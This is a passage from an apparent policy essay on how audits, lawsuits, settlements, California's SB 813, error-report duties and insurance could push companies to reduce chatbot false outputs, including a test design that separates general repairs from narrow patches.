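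Publicity can make answers worse if the operator prefers the false version. President Trump launched a government chatbot, America.gov, in September 2026. After news coverage, the administration appears to have changed it to stop correcting Trump's false claims, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026), which cites a CNN fact-checker.

In a similar case from the 1980s, American Airlines ran a booking system for travel agents that listed its own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. When Congress investigated, the airline's president defended this as the reason for building the system, and only regulation ended the practice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the case as an early example of an algorithm audit. Publicity probably works best when a fault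 embarrasses a company but doesn't earn it money.

### Telling a repair from a patch

A general repair makes a system less likely to produce a certain kind of false output, even on untested questions, while a patch changes only the answers to the tested questions or close variants of them. An auditor needs new questions to tell the two apart, because both give the same results on the original ones.

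The new questions must be as hard as the old ones. An auditor could write 240 questions about blood tests, publish a random half with the results, and keep the other half secret. After the company responds, the auditor asks all 240 again, along with reworded versions of the published questions.

| What changed | Published question | Same question, reworded | Secret question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company blocked the exact wording | No answer | Still wrong | Still wrong |
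| The company blocked the topic of that question | No answer | No answer | Still wrong |
| Somebody published a correction online | Usually right | Usually right | Still wrong |
| The company made a general repair | Right more often | Right more often | Right more often |

By this test, Google's first response to the liver story was a patch for exact wordings, which Google soon extended to the reworded searches. Nobody has published results for comparable questions about other blood tests, so it is unclear whether Google also fixed the problem more generally.

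Companies sometimes claim to have made a whole system more accurate. After AI Overviews produced some absurd answers in May 2024, Google announced "more than a dozen technical improvements", according to Value the Markets' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral*. Outsiders could not check the effect without a set of questions from before the changes. Oumi later found that the overviews had improved on SimpleQA, but that benchmark's questions are public, so Google could have used them to prepare its models.

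Chatbots also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with audits, mainly because developers release better models. To allow for this, the auditor can test some rival chatbots at the same time without publishing their results at first:

effect of exposure = improvement at the named company − improvement at the unnamed rivals

Both figures should come from the secret questions. Suppose the named company's fail rate on them falls from 30 to 15 per cent, while the rivals' falls from 30 to 22 per cent. Public exposure would then explain about seven of the 15 points. With 120 secret questions in each round, the auditor would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the fall from 30 to 15, but would need many more questions to measure the seven points reliably. Withholding the rivals' results leaves their users without a warning, so the auditor should publish those results after a few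 months and report dangerous errors immediately.

### Lawsuits and settlements

The evidence that lawsuits improve products is weaker still. None of the cases in Munich, Hamm, British Columbia, Georgia and Delaware produced a measurement of a chatbot's failure rate before and after the lawsuit. Some show changes to single topics. Aesthetify, for example, added a filter on the word "Facharzt" after a formal warning, long before the judgment.

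Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Meta had already stopped the chatbot from writing about him after he complained, but its voice feature continued to make false claims. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised and acknowledged that the fix had not solved the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, and he became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI. Their joint statement said that Meta had greatly improved the chatbot's accuracy but gave no figures.

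Court orders encourage narrow fixes because they usually prohibit particular statements. Google, for example, could obey the Munich injunction by blocking 15 sentences about two companies. Damages give a company more reason to reduce false outputs in general, since the next victim will probably complain about a different sentence. But a company that expects only a few claims may still find it cheaper to block names one at a time.

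A settlement could instead require regular outside tests with fresh questions. The FTC set a precedent in 2011, when its privacy settlements with Google and Facebook required an outside assessment of their privacy practices every two years for 20 years. Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, although the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had by then obtained data on tens of millions of users. Facebook had chosen and paid PwC. A settlement over false outputs should therefore let the claimant or the court choose the auditor, and should specify a failure rate for the auditor to measure.

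### Audit findings as proof of knowledge

Audits could also help claimants who have to prove fault, because a company that has received an audit report can hardly say it was unaware of the problem. Notice was already an issue in the Munich and Starbuck cases.

How much an audit report proves depends on how specific it is. Suppose a report shows that a chatbot invents malpractice findings for 3 per cent of the doctors it is asked about, and the chatbot later invents one about Volokh's imaginary Dr. Schmane. The report would help her show negligence, because the company knew of the danger and could have added a check, but it would not show that the company knew this accusation was false. If she were a public figure, she could still argue that ignoring the report was reckless, but her case would be much stronger if the report had named her.

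Liability gives companies a good reason to act on audit reports quickly, but also a reason to avoid learning about faults. A company that never tests how its chatbot describes doctors has no damaging results to hand over in a lawsuit. Other companies might stop outsiders from testing, or have their lawyers commission the tests in the hope of keeping the results confidential.

The law can reduce this temptation by penalizing ignorance too. A court could treat skipping a cheap and widely used test as careless, and a regulator could require such tests. The law can also protect companies that repair the faults they find. In American federal courts, claimants generally cannot use a later repair to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise leave faults in place. Claimants can still use a repair to show that the defendant controlled the product, if the defendant denies this, and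 the Hamm court used Aesthetify's filter in this way.

### Certification as a defence

Another approach rewards companies for passing an audit by making them harder to sue. State senator Jerry McNerney proposed this in California's SB 813. Private organisations designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI systems, and certification would have protected companies against claims for personal injury and property damage. The protection shrank as the bill progressed.

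| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the claimant shows otherwise |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | No defence. An audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

Supporters of California's SB 813 argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency, and that legal certainty would encourage companies to meet them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) found several ways the bill's original version could backfire. A business using a certified system would have a reason not to look for dangers, because it could lose its protection only if somebody proved intentional misconduct. Developers would have little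 reason to do more than certification required. Certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

If the eye clinic had noticed that its certified chatbot was giving the wrong waiting time and carelessly left it running, the infected patient could have recovered nothing under the March version. The May version would have been much better for the patient because it protected only developers and let the patient overcome the developer's presumption with evidence. The clinic would still have had to check its leaflets. Both 2025 versions were limited to personal injury and property damage. The signed act applies to any lawsuit alleging that an AI system caused harm, so an audit could also be relevant to a claim over a damaged reputation.

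The final act drops the attorney general's role and any presumption in the developer's favour. Audits are voluntary under the act, whose text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations". These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. The act makes the fact that an audit took place relevant in court, but does not specify how much weight a judge should give to a good or bad result. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed sensible standards.

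This is probably the right outcome for false outputs. A chatbot's fail rate can change with the next update or leaflet, so a certificate from January is poor evidence of reasonable care in November. A stronger defence might be acceptable if it covered only the tested version and subject, and lapsed as soon as the company learned of a serious error. Among other states, Virginia has ordered a study of such organisations, according to Fathom (2026), and Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot.

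### Duties to answer error reports

Companies could correct many errors without an audit or a lawsuit if they had to respond to people who notice them. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says it identified the misleading answer about liver tests in early 2025. Google removed the overviews about a year later, after the Guardian's investigation.

Existing reporting channels do not serve such a charity well. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting faults in AI, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Three of the four developer forms accepted only vulnerabilities, which would normally exclude an unintended error about blood tests. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but most did not collect details a developer needs to reproduce an error, such as the model's version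 and whether the person used the developer's website or another company's product.

Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same fault could affect several models. They built a reporting system that covers all types of flaw, requires only six fields, and can send one report to many developers and databases at once. The system is voluntary, and developers have no duty to reply to the reports they receive.

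A law could, for example, require a company to acknowledge each report of an error, try to reproduce it, and state within two weeks whether it had corrected the answer, blocked it or rejected the complaint. This would create a dated record for any later lawsuit, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the company a reason to take the report seriously. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software, which found that the prospect of public disclosure led companies to release patches sooner.

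The main danger is that companies may block answers instead of correcting them, because blocking takes less work. A politician could report a true but unwelcome statement, and a company with thousands of reports to process might suppress it. Competitors could use AI to write reports in bulk. Companies should be free to reject a report if they give reasons, and should publish how many answers they corrected and how many they blocked. An auditor could then check a sample, including reworded versions of the reported questions.

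### Insurance priced on audit results

Insurance turns the risk of future lawsuits into a cost that a business pays now. An insurer that trusted an audit could use the fail rate to set the price:

expected claims per year = answers × fail rate × share of false answers that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

Suppose a chain of clinics gives 100,000 aftercare answers a year, one false answer in 2,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs €10,000. If 4 per cent of the answers are false, the insurer should expect to pay €20,000 a year, compared with €5,000 if 1 per cent are false. If the insurer passed on the difference through its premiums, the chain would have a reason to spend up to €15,000 a year on removing old leaflets and testing its chatbot.

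In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London started selling a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses from chatbot errors. Armilla assesses a system first, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs worse than it did in the assessment.

Insurers may also be better than AI companies at choosing auditors. A developer that pays for its own audit benefits from a lenient one, whereas an insurer that relies on a lenient audit will charge too little for coverage and lose money on claims. Having insurers select the auditors would ease the conflict of interest that Raji and colleagues found in other industries.

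Insured businesses have less to lose from an error, so their policies should require them to pay part of each claim. An insurer might also discourage a clinic from admitting a mistake publicly, since an admission could bring more claims. A larger problem is that many clinics use the same model, so one faulty update could cause errors at thousands of them on the same day. Insurers that fear such a loss may refuse to cover AI or charge more than a small clinic can afford.

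The insurance premium would also reflect only the falsehoods that lead to claims. If a chatbot told a million people the wrong voting date, the company's insurer might pay nothing, and the premium would give the company no reason to correct the answer. A public audit could expose the error before the election.
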